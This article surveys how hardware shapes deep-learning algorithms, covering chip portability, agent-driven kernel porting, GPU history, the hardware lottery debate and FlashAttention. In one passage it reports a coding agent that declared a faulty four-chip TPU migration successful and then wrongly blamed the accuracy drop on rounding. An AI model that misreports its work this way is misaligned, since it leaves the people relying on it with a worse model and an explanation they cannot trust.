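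At the lowest level, the chip's number format affects the result. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, cannot represent 257 and rounds it to 256. Adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right therefore gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes such errors much smaller, but two kernels that add in different orders can still give slightly different results. Integer addition doesn't have this problem. *int-llm*, a tiny language model that trains and runs entirely in integer arithmetic, produces identical bytes on every platform its developer tested, from servers to microcontrollers.

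### A transformer on a 1970s minicomputer

An algorithm can also run without any of these layers. In 2026 the programmer Damien Boureille, writing as dbrll in *ATTN/11*, trained a small transformer on a PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer, with a program written in the machine's assembly language. The network has 1,216 weights and one attention layer, the part of a transformer that lets each position in a sequence use information from the others. It learned to reverse sequences of eight digits, which requires moving each digit to a place that depends only on its original position.

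The program uses no floating-point arithmetic. It represents fractions as whole-number multiples of 1/256 in the forward pass and of 1/32,768 for the gradients, and it keeps a 32-bit master copy of each weight. A table of 256 stored values replaces the exponential function.

| Version | Training steps | Time on the PDP-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Fortran, one step size for all weights | 1,500 | 6.5 hours (estimate) |
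| Separate step sizes for three groups of weights | 600 | 2.5 hours (estimate) |
| Assembly language and fixed-point numbers | 350 | 5.5 minutes |

Tom's Hardware's *Veteran Windows dev shows off AI running on 47-year-old PDP11* reports a second run, by Dave Plummer, that took about 3.5 minutes on a PDP-11/44.

This shows that the architecture and backpropagation can run on a machine built decades before the transformer, but Boureille had to adapt the rest of the learning algorithm. He used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the optimizer in Karpathy's *microgpt*. Adam stores two extra numbers for every weight, and each update needs a square root and a division, which are slow on a PDP-11. He tuned the step sizes by hand, which is practical with only three groups of weights.

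The experiment doesn't show that a transformer would have been useful in the 1970s, since an ordinary program can reverse eight digits without training. Assuming 6 operations per weight per token, a common rule of thumb, the whole run took about 20 million operations, or roughly 60,000 a second. At that speed, the billion-weight network from the first section would take around 60 million years to train, even if it fitted in memory.

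Boureille started from a published design and checked the arithmetic on a modern computer before writing the assembly code, with AI tools as assistants. A researcher in 1975 would have had to invent attention and then see its promise in networks this small, so the project does not show that anyone would have found the transformer then.

### How portable the libraries were in 2023

Most researchers depend on libraries, which can be less portable than advertised. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) tested the portability of PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow, an older library from Google. Sara Hooker, one of the paper's authors, had earlier argued that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware, which she called winning the "hardware lottery".

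The sample from each library included the 20 functions that appear most often in public code, plus five random ones from each tenth of the popularity ranking. Exclusions left 63 to 65 functions per library. Each function's tests, adapted from the library's own, ran on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a Google v3-8 TPU. A function counted as a partial failure if some of its tests failed, and as a complete failure if it didn't run at all.

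| Library | Failed partly or completely on the GPU | Failed partly or completely on the TPU | Slower on the TPU, among functions timed on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

Functions failed most often because nobody had written the necessary kernel. Other failures occurred because one chip lacked certain number types, or because tests required more precision than the TPU provided. Popular functions did no better than obscure ones, and 46% of PyTorch's top 20 failed on the TPU.

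Of the 43 PyTorch functions that could be timed on both chips, 81.4% took more than ten times as long on the TPU as on the GPU. Sorting took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long. These ratios probably exaggerate the slowdown in real training, because the tests were very short and fixed delays, such as compiling the program or moving data, could account for most of the measured time. A two-dimensional convolution, which ran longer on the GPU, took 46 milliseconds there and 67 on the TPU. Mince and colleagues acknowledge that training, which runs for longer, may behave differently.

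Both libraries were tested on the same two chips, yet 44% of the PyTorch functions failed on the TPU, compared with only 3% of the JAX functions. Google designed JAX for the XLA compiler, while PyTorch's developers added XLA support later in a separate package. Much of the apparent mismatch between PyTorch programs and TPUs therefore came from unfinished software, which engineers could in principle complete without changing the chip or the algorithm.

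### Moving PyTorch projects to TPUs in 2026

By 2026, AI agents could do a good part of that work. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move ten PyTorch research projects from an Nvidia L4 GPU to a TPU v5e. Eight migrations succeeded, in that the TPU run either supported the original paper's main claim or matched a GPU run that had already missed it. Across the nine projects that ran to completion, the median difference between the GPU and TPU results was 0.43%. Five of the nine ran faster on the TPU, and four ran slower.

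The migrations took repeated attempts. Only one project ran properly after the agent's first round of changes, and 53 of 70 attempts failed, 26 of them without an error message. The most frequent cause was the graph layer, where repeated compilation and similar delays could make steps tens of times slower. The median migration took under two hours of agent time and cost $9.74 in tokens, and people intervened 2.4 times on average.

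In a separate test, a silent failure changed the learning algorithm. The project used gradient clipping, which shrinks the gradient when its length exceeds a limit, here 1. Accuracy was 86.54% on one TPU chip, almost identical to the GPU's 86.53%, but fell to 84.89% on four chips. The program had divided each group of 32 examples among the chips, and an old library clipped each chip's gradient before averaging instead of clipping the average. Suppose the four gradients are 4, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 1, which needs no clipping, but clipping first reduces the 4 to 1 and the average to 0.25. The agent reported success and, when Sun and colleagues asked about the lower accuracy, attributed the drop to the TPU's rounding, although the single-chip run used the same rounding without losing accuracy.

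Sun and colleagues also compared two backends, PyTorch/XLA and its successor TorchTPU, on the same TPU. Google and Meta released TorchTPU as open source in October 2026. With PyTorch/XLA, a training run took 2.44 hours and kept the chip busy 11% of the time. With TorchTPU, the run took 1.98 hours and kept the chip busy 88% of the time. The GPU took 3.68 hours. The two TPU runs used different versions of PyTorch, so the backend may not explain the whole difference between them.

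### One model on three families of chip

Anthropic serves its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims for the same quality on all three. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes several weeks when it did not meet that aim. One fault, unrelated to the type of chip, sent requests to the wrong servers. The other two affected only TPUs. In one of them, a faulty setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.

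The remaining fault began with rounding. To write its next token, the model finds the most probable candidates, and on TPUs the probabilities are spread over several chips. The model computed them in 16-bit numbers, but the XLA compiler converted some operations to 32 bits because the TPU's vector unit works natively in that format. Different steps could then rank different tokens highest, and the program sometimes dropped the most probable token. Engineers had worked around the symptom in December 2024. When they fixed the underlying mismatch in August 2025, they removed the workaround and exposed a deeper fault. A fast, approximate routine for finding the top tokens worked correctly on CPUs but sometimes returned completely wrong results on TPUs, and only for certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests.

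Anthropic switched to an exact routine and more 32-bit arithmetic, which slightly reduced efficiency. Its usual benchmarks had not revealed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated bad token. A frontier laboratory can evidently run one model on three families of chips, but each platform needs its own optimizations and checks. This example involves running finished models, and training on several kinds of chips could bring other difficulties.

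### Moving DeepSeek's models to Huawei's chips

In China, the move away from Nvidia is partly due to limited supply. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes DeepSeek as a laboratory with strong models that can't buy the compute it needs, and Huawei as a chip maker without a frontier laboratory to prove its chips.

Yu tried to run DeepSeek-V4-Flash, including a version that also handles images, on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 accelerators. Both versions eventually worked, and the image version matched or exceeded reference scores on two benchmarks. Getting them to work took twelve patches to Huawei's version of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Yu also had to turn off several features that would have increased speed and add a monitor that restarted the service after hardware-level faults. One bug merged parallel streams of data whenever one group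 of chips handed its work to the next, corrupting the output without raising an error. Throughput peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests and collapsed at six or more. Yu attributes most of the trouble to young software that nobody had tested with this combination of features, and expects later versions to fix some of it. Yu used only one machine and ran no matching test on GPUs.

Training is harder, as Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, but it has progressed too. *SLAI T-Rex* describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on Ascend 910C chips. With the publicly available recipe, utilization was 11.67%. Better division of the work among chips, better use of memory and faster kernels raised it to 34.22%, within the range of the GPU and TPU runs in the first section (21% to 46%).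 Utilization is relative to each chip's own peak, so these figures don't show whether Ascend chips are as fast as Nvidia's.

The chip ran familiar operations much more efficiently than unfamiliar ones. Matrix multiplication kernels kept the matrix unit busy 85% to 95% of the time. In DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces arithmetic by looking at only part of the earlier text, the backward pass took 17% of all kernel time, more than the ordinary matrix multiplications. The vector unit did arithmetic for only about a tenth of that pass, and most of the rest went to fetching scattered data and working out where to find it. *SLAI T-Rex* traces this to irregular memory access in the model's design. The kernel might also run poorly on a GPU, so the measurement doesn't prove a mismatch specific to Ascend.

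DeepSeek has since taken on some of the porting itself. On September 30, 2026, it released Ascend versions of its main kernel libraries, and on December 1 it published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run models on Ascend chips. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports DeepSeek's claim that its own operations have validated the chips for serving models at the highest standard. Training a new model from scratch on these chips is still a plan. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that the company intends to use them as the main training hardware for its next generation.

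### AI agents as kernel writers

If a new chip's main handicap is missing or slow kernels, agents that write kernels could remove much of it. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao et al., 2026) gave several agents the same 110 PyTorch operators to implement on six hardware platforms, with up to 30 minutes for each operator. The agents wrote in Triton, a kernel language with compilers for all six platforms. A kernel counted as correct only if it passed every test across different table sizes, number types and memory layouts. Speed is relative to the existing PyTorch implementation on the same platform, so 0.5 means half as fast.

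| Platform | Claude Code with Opus 4.6: correct | Its speed | AutoKernel with GLM-5.0: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 92% | 0.86 | 87% |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 | 56% |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 | 64% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83 | 25% |
| Anonymous platform A | 89% | 0.18 | 53% |
| Anonymous platform B | 96% | 0.89 | 59% |

Claude Code wrote correct kernels almost as reliably on unfamiliar chips as on Nvidia's, but AutoKernel, an agent specialized in kernels, did not. Some failures came from the platforms' software, such as a compiler for Moore Threads chips that rejected programs mixing 32-bit and 64-bit integers. The same work also took 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens on the other five platforms as on Nvidia's, which Zang and colleagues call an "agentic portability tax".

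Correct kernels were often slow. On platform A, Claude Code's kernels ran at less than a fifth of the speed of the existing ones. In a separate set of 50 tasks, its kernels were correct 94% of the time but ran only half as fast as Nvidia's cuBLAS library. AKO4all, an agent that keeps optimizing after a kernel works, produced kernels that were about as fast as the existing PyTorch ones on the A100 and 7% to 12% faster on four of the other platforms. Most figures come from a single run of each agent, and the models were several months old when the study appeared.

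Better results have come from engineers who gave agents detailed knowledge of the target chips. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes such a system at Meta, which trains recommendation models on both AMD and Nvidia GPUs. One kernel took twice as long on AMD's MI350X as on Nvidia's B200. Most of its time went to atomic additions, a known weak point of AMD's design, in which many parts of the chip update the same numbers in memory without overwriting one another. The agent's version cut the kernel's time on the AMD chip from 32 milliseconds to 14. This made the kernel 15–20% faster than on the Nvidia chip and sped up training of the whole model by 25%. Across dozens of other kernels in use at Meta, the system succeeded more than 80% of the time.

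### Whether cheaper porting separates hardware and algorithms

Meta's result shows how easily unfinished software can be mistaken for a property of the hardware. Before the rewrite, a comparison of the two chips on this kernel would have favoured Nvidia's by a factor of two. Afterward it favoured AMD's, although neither the chips nor the learning algorithm had changed. Some of the coupling that researchers observe between hardware and algorithms comes from unfinished software, and porting can remove it with little effort.

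Better kernels can't remove all of the dependence between algorithms and hardware, because chips differ in which operations they run efficiently and algorithms differ in which operations they need. Even if every algorithm ran at its best possible speed on every machine, the best algorithm could still depend on the machine. The results in *SLAI T-Rex* hint at this limit. Its kernel-writing agent made one normalization kernel, a simple operation with a wasteful implementation, 11.9 times as fast, but it made the sparse-attention kernels only 1.09 to 1.24 times as fast. The sparse-attention kernels may be close to the fastest the chip can run them, or the agent may have missed a better design.

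Cheap porting still affects which chip people choose. In Sun and colleagues' faster TPU example, each training run cost $2.37, compared with $3.14 on the GPU. At their median migration price, that $0.77 saving would cover the cost of the agent's tokens after 13 runs. A laboratory that trains the same network hundreds of times would switch to the TPU, while a researcher who wanted to try an idea once would stay on the GPU unless the idea ran badly there. As migration gets cheaper, researchers can test more ideas on chips that suit them.

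Making kernels easier to write can also encourage closer coupling between models and chips, because a laboratory can then write special kernels for every combination of the two. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that combines so many operations into each kernel that most of its layers need only 15 kernels to read a prompt and 11 to generate text. Porting it to a new chip therefore involves fewer kernels, but several of them are large and closely fitted to this design. DeepSeek is also reportedly influencing Huawei's future chips (Hess, 2026, *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*).

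On this evidence, easier porting mainly reduces the work that coupling between algorithms and hardware creates. What a network learns comes closest to being independent of the hardware, since a careful port gives nearly the same accuracy on a different chip. Speed and cost still depend on the pairing. Even the accuracy is assured only if someone checks it, and agents have not made checking nearly as easy as writing the code. The faulty four-chip run finished normally, and only a comparison with the GPU's results showed that it had trained a worse model.

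## How neural networks came to depend on graphics processors

Programs for neural networks usually run first on Nvidia GPUs and later, if at all, on other chips. Nobody planned this, and neural networks and graphics chips developed separately for decades. People can cite this history both for and against the view that hardware and algorithms progress independently.

### Two separate histories

Early work on backpropagation and convolutional networks did not need unusual computers. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) reports that researchers published backpropagation at least three times between 1963 and 1988. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and an early one appeared in 1982. LeCun and colleagues combined the two ideas in 1989 in a network for reading zip codes, which they trained on a Sun workstation.

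Graphics hardware developed over the same decades to draw video games and animated films. The chip has to compute a colour for every pixel on the screen many times a second. By the early 2000s, programmers could write their own short programs, called shaders, for two stages of this work. A vertex shader runs once for each corner of a shape, and a pixel shader runs once for each pixel the shape covers.

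Several groups built special computers for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s. Hooker explains that these machines were short-lived because each new version was expensive and there was no consumer market to pay for it. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard wrote that dedicated hardware "typically ends up in disaster because of cost, obsolescence, and poor software". They proposed using graphics cards, which every PC had by then. Their small two-layer network trained and ran more than three times as fast on a graphics card as on a 3 GHz Pentium 4.

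### Drawing a matrix product

A year earlier, Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, had sped up a program that finds text in images. The program used a neural network to classify each pixel as part of a letter or not, based on the 11 by 11 window around it. Processing one window at a time means multiplying a table of weights by a single list of inputs. Oh and Jung placed the lists for many windows side by side, which turned the work into one large matrix multiplication.

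They then had the graphics card compute the matrix product by drawing it as an image. They stored the weights as one texture (an image that the card normally pastes onto a surface) and the inputs as another, and had the card draw a rectangle covering the whole screen. The vertex shader labelled the rectangle's corners so that the pixel in row i and column j received row i of the weights and column j of the inputs. The pixel shader multiplied the two lists element by element and summed the products. Another drawing pass then applied the network's nonlinear function to every pixel.

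The CPU took 11.743 (the published table gives no unit, but seconds seem likely) and the graphics card took 0.530, making it about 22 times as fast. Creating the textures took 0.469 of the graphics card's time, so the arithmetic was nearly 200 times as fast as on the CPU. Oh and Jung used the graphics card only to run a trained network, not to train one.

Graphics processors suit matrix multiplication because it has the same structure as drawing. No entry in a matrix product depends on any other entry, and a pixel's colour seldom depends on its neighbour's, so the chip can run one short program many thousands of times on different data, in any order. A CPU uses much of its area for caches and control logic, which help with programs whose next step is hard to predict. A GPU uses more of its area for arithmetic, and works on one group of threads while another waits for data from memory.

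### From shaders to AlexNet

Expressing a neural network as graphics operations was awkward. Gauntt (2010), in *Implementing NN on GPU*, describes early GPU versions that relied on DirectX, Microsoft's graphics software, or on assembly code hand-tuned for particular cards. Nvidia then introduced CUDA, a system for programming its GPUs without going through graphics.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used CUDA to train networks on a GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 cores. They mainly tested restricted Boltzmann machines, layers that learn patterns from unlabelled data and that researchers stacked to make deeper networks. They kept the weights on the card throughout and sent over the training images in large batches, because copying data to and from the card could take far longer than the arithmetic. The table gives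 the time to process a million examples.

| Weights (millions) | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
| 4.2 | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 |
| 37 | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 |
| 45 | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 |

Between the second and third rows of Raina and colleagues' timings, the GPU's time per weight fell by only about 15%, while the CPU's more than tripled. Most of the jump in speedup from 16 to 68 therefore came from the CPU slowing down, and the top figure of 72.6 may partly reflect a limit of that one computer. Raina and colleagues instead attribute the larger speedups to large matrices, which give the GPU more work to do in parallel.

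They also tried sparse coding, a method that describes each image as a combination of a few building blocks. The usual algorithm did not suit a GPU, so they wrote a new one in which each thread adjusts a single number. It ran 5 to 15 times as fast as the old algorithm on the CPU. They did not compare it with the new algorithm on the CPU, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the GPU. The gain was smallest when most of the numbers in the solution were zero, because the old algorithm could then skip much of the work.

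In 2012, AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest after training on two GPUs. The same year, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a large network that learned to recognize cats. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, from 2013, describes the choice between adding machines to a cluster and putting GPUs in each machine. According to Hooker, the system in that paper learned the same cat-recognition task with a small number of GPUs.

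### Inventing, testing and adopting

This history supports independence only at some stages. Researchers invented backpropagation and convolutional networks without special hardware, and graphics engineers did not need neural networks because the games market funded their chips. Researchers could also already test small networks in 1989.

It was much harder to test whether far larger networks would be far better. Raina and colleagues wanted to train a deep belief network (a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines) with 100 million weights, while those they found in earlier papers had between 1.6 and 3.8 million. At the speeds in the table, showing ten million images to the 45-million-weight layer would take two weeks on the CPU and less than five hours on the GPU. A researcher usually has to try many settings before a method works, and few can spend two weeks on each. Researchers without a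 GPU could therefore think of the method but had little chance of finding out how good it was.

Adoption also depended on price. By 2012, Google had trained a large network on a large cluster of ordinary processors, whereas AlexNet needed only two graphics cards. Deep learning depended on having enough compute, and the type of hardware determined how much that compute cost.

Without GPUs, the wait might have been about a decade longer. If CPUs had kept doubling in speed every two years, they would have needed seven to twelve years to match GPUs that were 13 to 73 times faster. This crude estimate could well be too low, since Raina and colleagues were already pointing out that the clock speed of single processors had reached a power limit. Progress also required more data, which a faster chip would not have supplied. AlexNet learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs, while the 1989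 network learned from 7,291 digits.

### The hardware lottery argument

Hooker uses the long delay before neural networks succeeded as her main example of a *hardware lottery*, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. She argues that for decades, general-purpose processors improved so predictably that any specialized machine soon fell behind. Chip makers therefore had little reason to try unusual designs, and machine learning researchers came to treat the computer as a fixed constraint.

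An idea needs several things to succeed and can fail if any one of them is missing. Without a suitable machine, the experiments fail and other researchers conclude that the idea was bad. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he had trouble making precise enough parts, and others had to rediscover its principles a century later. Neural networks were held back for some three decades, in Hooker's view because CPUs were badly suited to multiplying matrices. Software can also hold an idea back. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers favoured LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules well, and most people who wanted a neural network had to write it in a lower-level language such as C++. Hooker thinks this helped to keep rule-based AI popular.

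More recently, as general-purpose processors stopped improving so quickly, companies turned to chips specialized for neural networks. Hooker puts the cost of a new chip at $30–80 million, so designers concentrate on operations that they expect to stay in demand, above all matrix multiplication. This makes mainstream research cheaper and other approaches more expensive by comparison. Her example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to cope better with rotated objects. Barham and Isard reported in 2019 that its unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls the lottery "double-edged" because concentrating effort delays some ideas but speeds up others.

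Coding agents can now make it easier to use less common methods by writing the missing kernels, but they can't add a circuit that the chip lacks.

### Which losers were unlucky

It is easy to show that a winning method suited the hardware of its time. Calling a losing method unlucky also requires showing that it would have done better on other hardware, which Hooker concedes is hard.

Neural networks are her best case, because an old method won once the hardware changed. Her other examples are weaker. Babbage's engine was delayed, but it did not lose to an inferior rival. LISP suited rule-based AI partly because John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, created it for that work, so the idea shaped the tool as well as the reverse. Capsule networks show that an unusual design can be hard to test, but a fast capsule network might still have been worse than an ordinary one. *The Giant Hippocampus*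 (2026), an essay on the dominance of the transformer, makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. It argues that the transformer's fit with GPUs changed which ideas were practical enough to dominate research, but that this does not prove the alternatives were superior.

### Whether fitting the hardware is a merit

One could also reject the distinction between luck and merit. Someone training a model wants the best result from a limited budget. If one method uses operations that available hardware happens to run efficiently, it is the better method for that person, and its success is not unfair.

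The best-known statement close to this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation eventually outperform others by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) quotes his description of a recurring pattern, in which building researchers' own knowledge into a system helps at first and then stops helping, and the breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning. In a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind apply this argument to the lottery, writing that deep learning "won fair and square" by delivering results on big hardware.

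I don't think Sutton's argument gets quite that far, though it is a good explanation of why learning beat hand-written knowledge.

Sutton bases his argument in "The Bitter Lesson" on the falling cost per unit of computation, and he treats all computation as interchangeable. On specialized chips, however, the cost of matrix multiplication falls faster than that of other operations. Two learning methods may make equally good use of more computation, yet only one may rely on the operations whose cost is falling fastest. Sutton's argument gives no reason to think the other method is worse.

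Hooker argued in 2020 that relying on specialized chips is a bet on how much future algorithms will resemble today's. She doubted that adding weights would keep producing large gains. Between two versions of Inception, an image classifier, the number of weights nearly doubled, from 21.8 to 41.1 million, but accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 80%. She also pointed to the brain, which uses very little energy and appears to learn through local changes instead of one global update. The Inception figures don't refute Sutton, whose claim is about which methods perform best as compute gets cheaper, not how fast those methods improve. The brain is better evidence that other good designs exist, but it doesn't show that anyone could find one by building different chips.

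Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), argues that small recent models such as Llama-3 8B beat much larger older ones such as BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights. But Llama-3 8B took more compute to train, at 6 FLOP per weight per token, because Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens and BLOOM was trained on fewer than 400 billion. In any case, the hardware lottery is mainly about the kind of compute rather than the amount.

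A better answer to the merit argument is that the cost of running a method depends on the available chips, so a method can be the best value for money today partly because of how earlier chips were designed. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe a loop in which chips favour certain algorithms, those algorithms come to dominate, and companies then build chips that favour them even more. Other kinds of hardware go unused because they lack support, and without users that support doesn't develop. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg suggest making existing accelerators more general, as Nvidia did when it made its graphics chips programmable before AlexNet.

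### Tests with data

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 5,357 language-processing papers from 2020 to 2025, 111 of which had won awards. Using ten times as many GPUs was associated with 1.7 times the odds of an award, while using a newer generation of chip made no clear difference. Groups with more GPUs probably differ in other ways too, and a comparison among GPU users can't show much about ideas that don't suit GPUs.

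Hardware can also rule out an idea before anyone compares it with others. *Rank Portability Does Not Imply Feasibility Portability* (2026) found that rankings of network designs carry over from one device to another better than the set of designs that fit within each device's limits.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) compared 20 proposed changes to the transformer and found that most did not carry over to models of one to three billion weights. This makes it less likely that the standard design persists only out of habit. But the study retrained only the unmodified baseline on a second kind of chip, because repeating all 20 changes would have cost about as much as the original experiment at that size, so it can't show whether any of the unsuccessful changes would have beaten the baseline on different hardware.

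Recurrent networks read a text one token at a time and update a hidden state after each, so no step can start until the one before it finishes. Transformers replaced them partly because a transformer can process a whole training text in parallel. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid most of the waiting. The method treats all the hidden states as unknowns in one system of equations, guesses them all at once, and then corrects the guesses in parallel with Newton's method, which repeatedly solves a simpler, linear version of the system. Three rounds of correction were enough for the paper's networks, and the method was up to 665 times as fast as computing the states one at a time.

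This let them train two older recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU, with about 7 billion weights each. They compared these networks with a transformer and with Mamba2, a newer recurrent design whose simpler, linear updates are easier to run in parallel. Perplexity measures how uncertain a network is about the next token, so lower is better. The other two columns show scores on multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning.

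| Network | Perplexity | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 8.62 | 69.8% | 65.2% |
| LSTM, adapted | 9.16 | 62.5% | 57.7% |
| GRU, adapted | 9.19 | 65.9% | 61.4% |
| Transformer | 9.55 | 63.0% | 61.5% |

Both older designs had lower perplexity than the transformer, but their test scores were mixed. In a separate test with single-layer networks, the older designs solved a parity task perfectly, while the transformer and Mamba2 did little better than chance.

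The result supports Hooker's view that a method can lose because it is slow to train on the available machines. But Danieli and colleagues had to change the older designs to suit the GPU. They made each number in the hidden state depend only on its own previous value (and, in the LSTM, on one partner) instead of on every number in the previous state, because the full calculation would be far too demanding. They also added layers from Mamba that the transformer did not have, so the recurrent part may not account for the whole difference. Recurrent networks seem to have been unlucky, but a better parallel algorithm removed much of their disadvantage without any change to the chip.

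## Data movement and parallel execution

The parallel method in *ParaRNN* does more arithmetic than computing a recurrent network's hidden states one at a time, but it is much faster. An operation count can't explain the speedup because it leaves out the time a chip spends moving numbers to its arithmetic units and waiting for earlier results. Both depend on the algorithm as well as the chip.

### The roofline model

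An accelerator keeps most of its data in a large memory next to the processor, called high-bandwidth memory or HBM. The processor itself has a much smaller and faster memory. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from HBM, and the roofline model uses it to estimate the highest speed the program can reach:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

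Bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second. When a program has low arithmetic intensity, meaning it performs few operations per byte moved, bandwidth limits its speed. Above a certain intensity, the arithmetic units are fully busy, and raising the intensity further does not make the program faster.

NVIDIA's B200 has a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. Its memory bandwidth is 8 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. A program therefore needs 281 operations per byte transferred to reach the peak. The table compares two tasks. The first multiplies two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices, assuming that each matrix crosses between HBM and the processor only once. The second, adapted from *Memory-Bound Inference*, generates one token with a language model of 7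 billion weights, which requires reading all the weights.

| On a B200, with 16-bit numbers | One large matrix multiplication | One token from a 7-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1,100 billion | 14 billion |
| Data moved | 0.4 GB | 14 GB |
| Operations per byte | 2,731 | 1 |
| Attainable speed (trillion operations per second) | 2,250 | 8 |
| Shortest possible time | 0.49 ms | 1.75 ms |

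The token needs about an eightieth of the operations but takes 3.6 times as long, and the arithmetic units run at less than 0.4% of their peak. The usual remedy is to serve many users at once. The chip then reads each weight once and uses it for all of them, so 100 users raise the arithmetic intensity to about 100. Reaching the peak would take about 281 users, and more in practice because the chip must also read a separate record of earlier tokens for each user.

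The roofline model also shows why hardware and algorithm cannot in general be separated. In this model, running time is the larger of operations divided by peak arithmetic speed and bytes moved divided by bandwidth. Suppose method A performs 9 trillion operations and moves 8 GB, while method B performs 3 trillion and moves 64 GB. On a B200, A takes 4 milliseconds and B takes 8. On a chip with the same bandwidth but a tenth of the arithmetic speed, A takes 40 milliseconds and B takes about 13, so the ranking reverses. If arithmetic were the bottleneck in all four cases, B would be three times as fast as A on both chips.

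These times are lower limits because they assume that the chip fetches data and calculates at the same time, and they ignore latency, the delay before the first byte arrives. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each GPU generation, while memory latency has not improved.

### FlashAttention

The transformer's attention layer is a good example of how much data movement can cost. The layer gives each token three lists of d numbers, called its query, key and value. It multiplies a token's query by every token's key to get a row of scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values with those weights. For N tokens,

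S = QKᵀ/√d, P = softmax(S), O = PV

where softmax works on one row at a time.

A standard implementation writes the N × N table S to HBM, reads it back to compute P, then writes P and reads it back. With 16-bit numbers this moves about 8N² bytes, while the two matrix multiplications take 4N²d operations. The intensity is therefore about d/2, or 64 for a common d of 128, which is less than a quarter of what the B200 needs. Storing S is also a problem, because for 32,768 tokens it takes 2.1 GB, while Q, K, V and O together take 34 MB.

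*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids storing either table. Its kernel loads a block of queries, keys and values into the fast memory on the processor, computes that block's scores and uses them immediately. This is difficult because softmax depends on the whole row. Each weight is e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all the scores in the row, and implementations first subtract the row's largest score so that the exponentials don't become too large for the number format.

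The kernel solves this with a running softmax. For each row, it tracks the largest score (m), the sum of the exponentials (ℓ) and the weighted sum of the values (o) so far. When a new block contains a larger score, the kernel multiplies the old ℓ and o by e^(old m − new m) before adding the new terms. After the last block, it divides o by ℓ.

A small example, using powers of 2 instead of e, shows that this gives the same answer. The scores are 1, 2 and 3 and the values are 10, 20 and 40, with the first two of each in one block. After that block, m = 2, ℓ = ½ + 1 = 1.5 and o = 5 + 20 = 25. The third score raises m to 3, so the kernel halves ℓ and o and adds the new terms, giving ℓ = 0.75 + 1 = 1.75 and o = 12.5 + 40 = 52.5. The result is 52.5/1.75 = 30. Computing the row all at once, with weights of 2/14, 4/14 and 8/14, also gives 30. On a real chip the two versions can differ slightly because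 they round in different places.

*Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) notes that the method reduces memory use from the order of N² to the order of N. Traffic to HBM still grows as N². *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives this traffic as proportional to N²d²/M, where d is the length of the queries and keys and M is the size of the fast memory, so traffic falls as the chip's fast memory grows and rises as the network's queries and keys get longer.

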